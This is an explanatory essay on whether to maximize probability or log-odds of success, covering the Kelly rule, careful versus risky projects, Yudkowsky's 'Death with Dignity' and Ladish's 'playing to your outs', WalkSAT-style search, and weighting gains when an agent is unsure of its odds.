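Repeating a bet does not by itself justify the small stakes that the Kelly rule recommends. *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility* criticizes the common argument that a gambler should maximize expected value for a single bet but follow Kelly when bets repeat, and holds that the best reasons for the rule rely on logarithmic utility. Staking everything on the 51% bet ten times in a row multiplies the average bankroll by 1.22, while staking Kelly's 2% each time multiplies it by 1.004. Smaller stakes can be better when there is a ceiling on what the gambler can win. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* discusses a series of bets with a pharmacist, where the number of lives saved depends on the winnings. If the pharmacist will play only ten rounds, nothing beats staking everything every time, but over a very large number of rounds, staking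 a fraction of the bankroll each time can bring the chance of saving everyone close to 1.

Probabilities also have a ceiling of 1. Suppose a team starts with a 0.1% chance of success and has a fixed number of rounds. A careful project doubles the odds. In the first round only, the team can instead take a gamble with a 60% chance of quadrupling the odds and a 40% chance of reducing them to zero.

| Rounds in total | Careful in every round | Gamble first, then careful |
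|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.24% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 7 | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 40.3% |

The gamble is better than the careful project with up to seven rounds, but worse with eight or more. In this example, caution is better only if it would eventually raise the team's chance of success above 20%. A team that averages log-odds over the gamble's outcomes would refuse it in every row, because ruin has log-odds of minus infinity. It would even refuse a gamble with a 99% chance of raising p to 99.9% if the other 1% meant ruin.

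Opportunities that add a fixed number of percentage points cause a related problem. Adding five points improves the chance of success equally from any starting point, but it raises log-odds by 5.7 bits from 0.1% and only 0.3 bits from 50%. An agent that maximizes log-odds and expects such an opportunity later has less reason to protect its present odds, since the five points will arrive whatever those odds are.

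### An agent that expects to gain log-odds

The commenter objected that an agent that expected repeated gains should raise its estimate at once. An agent's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later, a principle called *conservation of expected evidence*. Suppose a team reports a 0.1% chance of success but is certain to carry out ten careful projects, each of which doubles the odds. Its chance of success is already 50.6%, because the 0.1% estimate leaves out the team's future work.

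The logarithm makes the objection stronger. Because ln p is concave, an agent with sound estimates can expect news to lower its ln p on average, but never to raise it. If its estimated chance of success is below 50%, it can expect its log-odds to rise only if some possible news would take that chance above 50%.

The agent can avoid the contradiction by tracking a different quantity, the chance of success if all efforts stopped now. For the team, this chance starts at 0.1%, and each project doubles the odds. It can grow predictably, as a bank balance does on payday. The commenter seemed to allow for something like this by suggesting that a more "causal" model might not make the immediate update.

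This answers the formal objection, but a pessimist then has to explain why many rounds remain. In his post, Yudkowsky predicts a handful of projects worth a few more bits, then further bad news and defeat. Taken literally, that forecast belongs near the top of the table, where the gamble is better.

A pessimist can still have a good reason for caution. Suppose the team is 99% sure that it has only one round and thinks there is a 1% chance it has ten. Its overall chance of success is 0.70% with the careful project and 0.64% if it gambles. The team expects to fail either way, but 72% of its chance with the careful project comes from the unlikely ten-round case. The bankroll argument therefore requires that most of the remaining chance of success lie in futures where the work goes on for a long time, which a team can check by calculating p.

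The stopped-now measure also undervalues information. The free test in the earlier example identifies which of three strains a patient has, but it aids recovery only if the doctor then prescribes the matching drug. If all efforts stopped when the result came back, nobody would prescribe the drug, so the test would get no credit. Treating the test and the prescription as one project fixes this. On the doctor's present information, the project raises the chance of recovery from 5% to 8%, a gain of 0.50 in log-odds. Averaging the log-odds after each possible result would bring back the penalty for learning, so both probabilities in a comparison must be based on the same information.

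### A target for step-by-step search

When p is close to zero, few projects change it noticeably. The commenter who raised the objection still saw why improving log-odds might help someone improve a plan one step at a time, and compared it to *WalkSAT*, an algorithm for satisfiability problems. Solving such a problem means setting several on–off variables so that they meet every condition on a list. A setting that violates even one condition is not a solution, but the algorithm can work toward one by reducing the number of violated conditions.

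As Interian et al. (2023) describe, algorithms of this family start from a random setting and stop if it solves the problem. Otherwise they choose one variable, flip it and check again, until they find a solution or reach a limit on the number of steps, so they can report failure even when a solution exists.

A small puzzle shows how a relaxed target can be both useful and dangerous. Three switches must meet seven conditions. At least one switch must be on, and for each of the six ordered pairs of switches, if the first is on, the second must be on too. The only solution is to turn on all three.

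| Switches on | Conditions violated |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 2 |
| Two | 2 |
| Three | 0 |

A search algorithm that accepted only improvements would stay at "none" forever, one condition short of success. One that sometimes accepts a worse count can get through the middle rows. Both use the count only to choose where to go next, and end the search only at a setting that meets every condition. A research team can likewise use a relaxed score to choose its next experiment, but it should judge finished plans by their chance of success.

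Log-odds are only loosely comparable to WalkSAT's count of violated conditions. The count gives information beyond whether the problem is solved, but log-odds give no information beyond the chance of success, p, and rank any two plans in the same order as p does. Someone who can't tell whether a plan's chance is 0.01% or 0.02% also can't tell what its log-odds are.

The scale helps only if people can judge a change in the chance of success without knowing the chance itself, as with the first digit of the lock. A reader who defended Yudkowsky in the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* argued that people can see that one plan has more "dignity" than another even when both appear to leave the chance of survival at 0%. The reader conceded that anyone who doubts this ability should find the approach unconvincing. A commenter on the original post said they had never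 seen an argument about humanity's chances rigorous enough for log-odds arithmetic to be useful.

In practice, the help comes from good intermediate signs of progress, such as a solved subproblem or a cheaper experiment. Game-playing systems learn from such signs when engineers reward them for clearing levels. The case for ln p is stronger on hard prompts in language-model training, because the algorithm counts successes and the logarithm determines how strongly it responds to a rare one.

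### Morale and honest estimates

A person who believes that nothing will work may give up, even if some action would still help. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* lists three ways to avoid this: change your psychology, change your beliefs or change your goal. The first would be best, but it is very hard. According to the summary, Yudkowsky proposes changing the goal rather than the beliefs, because a false belief does more damage than a slightly wrong goal. Beliefs are connected, so someone who insists that a doomed plan will work will start making bad predictions about other things.

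Yudkowsky was especially worried about people who assume something improbable because they think they are doomed otherwise. In his view, they rarely do this only once. Each unpleasant fact prompts another convenient assumption, and the world they are planning for quickly becomes very unlikely. After three independent assumptions with a 10% chance each, they are planning for a world with a 0.1% chance of being real.

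Ladish shares the worry but dislikes "dying with dignity" as the remedy, since people associate the phrase with terminally ill patients who have accepted death. He suggests "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A losing player does this by working out which future draws could still win the game and making the plays that would take advantage of them. Ladish considers this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a more hopeful attitude. He warns that a real out has to exist before anyone can play to it, so much of the work may be looking for one.

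Readers replied that people facing a new problem do not know all their outs, as a card player often does. Suppose a bold plan has a 2% chance of success through the one out its supporters know of, but closes off every other route. A cautious plan has a 1% chance through the same out and another 3% through routes nobody has thought of yet. The bold plan looks better if only the known out is counted, by 2% to 1%, but the cautious plan has the higher total chance, by 4% to 2%. One reader also noted that a plan that does great damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so even a few people who mistake a reckless scheme for an out could do enough harm to outweigh the benefit to everybody else. Ladish accepted the concern, but thought that people inclined to such schemes tend to be bad at carrying them out. He was more worried that too few people were trying to devise good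 plans.

The evidence about morale is anecdotal. Ladish finds one phrase depressing and the other motivating, and says that a leading alignment researcher lost motivation after hearing repeatedly that every plan would fail. Others in the original thread found Yudkowsky's framing a relief. These reports are a reason to let people choose their own words, but they give little support for using the logarithm. Estimating p honestly guards against convenient assumptions as well as estimating log-odds honestly does, and a dishonest estimate makes both measures unreliable.

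### When the agent may be wrong about its odds

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post disagreed about what log-odds imply if pessimists are wrong about how bad things are. One thought log-odds were the right way to prepare for things turning out better than expected. Another pointed out that expected value favours actions that help if the pessimistic model is wrong and the true chance is near 50%, where success is easier to influence. Log-odds give no such preference, because a gain of one bit counts the same at any starting probability.

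Suppose an agent is 90% confident that it lives in a bleak world, where its chance of success is 0.1%, and assigns 10% probability to a hopeful one, where its chance is 30%. Its overall chance is 3.09%. It has time for one of two projects. The first would double its odds of success in the bleak world only, and the second would raise its odds by a fifth in the hopeful world only.

| | Double the odds in the bleak world | Raise the odds by a fifth in the hopeful world |
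|---|---|---|
| Chance in that world | From 0.1% to 0.2% | From 30% to 34% |
| Gain in the overall chance | 0.09 percentage points | 0.40 percentage points |
| Gain in the log-odds of the overall chance | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Gain in the average log-odds | 0.62 | 0.02 |

The second project adds more than four times as much to the chance of success as the first, but the first adds 34 times as much to the average log-odds. The mistake is averaging the log-odds of the two worlds, not using a logarithmic scale, since ranking the projects by the log-odds of the overall chance gives the correct order.

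The second project adds more to the overall chance of success whenever the agent gives the hopeful world a probability above 2.5%. An agent that averages log-odds would choose it only if that probability were above 79%.

An agent that chooses the second project still believes that it probably lives in the bleak world and gives the hopeful one only a 10% chance, so it isn't doing the wishful thinking that Yudkowsky criticized. His warning does apply to the other numbers, because plans tend to look better in a world imagined in order to feel hopeful. If the chance in the hopeful world were 3% instead of 30%, the second project would add only 0.06 percentage points and the first would be better. The agent should therefore examine the 30% at least as carefully as the 10%.

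There is a simple correction for small changes. The log-odds have slope 1/(p(1 − p)), so a small gain ΔL in log-odds raises p by about p(1 − p)ΔL. If world i has probability wᵢ and success chance pᵢ, the overall chance rises by about

Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ΔLᵢ.

The weight wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.0009 for the bleak world and 0.021 for the hopeful one, so a small gain in log-odds adds 23 times as much to the overall chance of success in the hopeful world. The formula gives an estimated gain of 0.06 percentage points for the first project and 0.38 for the second, which is accurate enough to rank them correctly.

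It becomes inaccurate when the changes are large. Multiplying the odds by 10 in a world with a 0.1% chance adds 0.89 percentage points there, but the formula gives only 0.23. For a change that multiplies the odds by k, the exact new chance is

kp/(1 − p + kp).

An agent with many projects should also recalculate the weights after each success, because each success changes p. In the bleak world, early gains make later ones more valuable, so a project that looks worthless alone may be worthwhile as one of ten.

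The weights make no difference if each project changes the log-odds by the same amount in every world, as distance swum does for the optimist and the pessimist. A project with a larger gain then raises p more in every world, and therefore raises the overall chance more. This is the exact condition under which plain log-odds can rank projects for an agent that is unsure of its odds. Similarly, ln p can rank projects if each project multiplies p by the same factor in every world, because it then multiplies the overall chance by that factor too.

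### Conditions for use and warning signs

Log-odds or ln p can guide everyday decisions under these conditions:

- The goal is still success itself, and somebody calculates p before any major commitment.
- The work adds to one hidden quantity with roughly logistic luck, which suits log-odds, or improves separate steps that must all succeed, which suits ln p.
- A project's gain compares the chance with it and the chance without it, using the same information for both.
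- Gains are similar in every world that the agent takes seriously. If they aren't, the agent weights each small gain by the world's probability times p(1 − p).
- If the agent turns down gambles to protect its odds, most of its chance of success lies in futures with many more opportunities.

Some decisions call for p directly:

- **A large one-off opportunity.** From a 0.1% chance, a final gamble with a 5% chance of complete success is far better than a careful project that doubles the odds, even if losing means ruin.
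- **A decision about what to find out.** The agent should compare the average chance of success with and without the evidence. If it instead averages the logarithms that might follow, it may refuse a useful test.
- **A price per bit.** A bit is worth about 0.1 percentage points at a 0.1% chance and 16.7 at 50%, so a fixed price will be badly wrong at one of them.
- **A chance close to certainty.** Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 3.3 bits but prevents only nine failures in ten thousand attempts.
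- **A rising score that nobody can explain.** If a team reports more dignity every month but can't name a route to success that has become more likely, it may be improving only the score.
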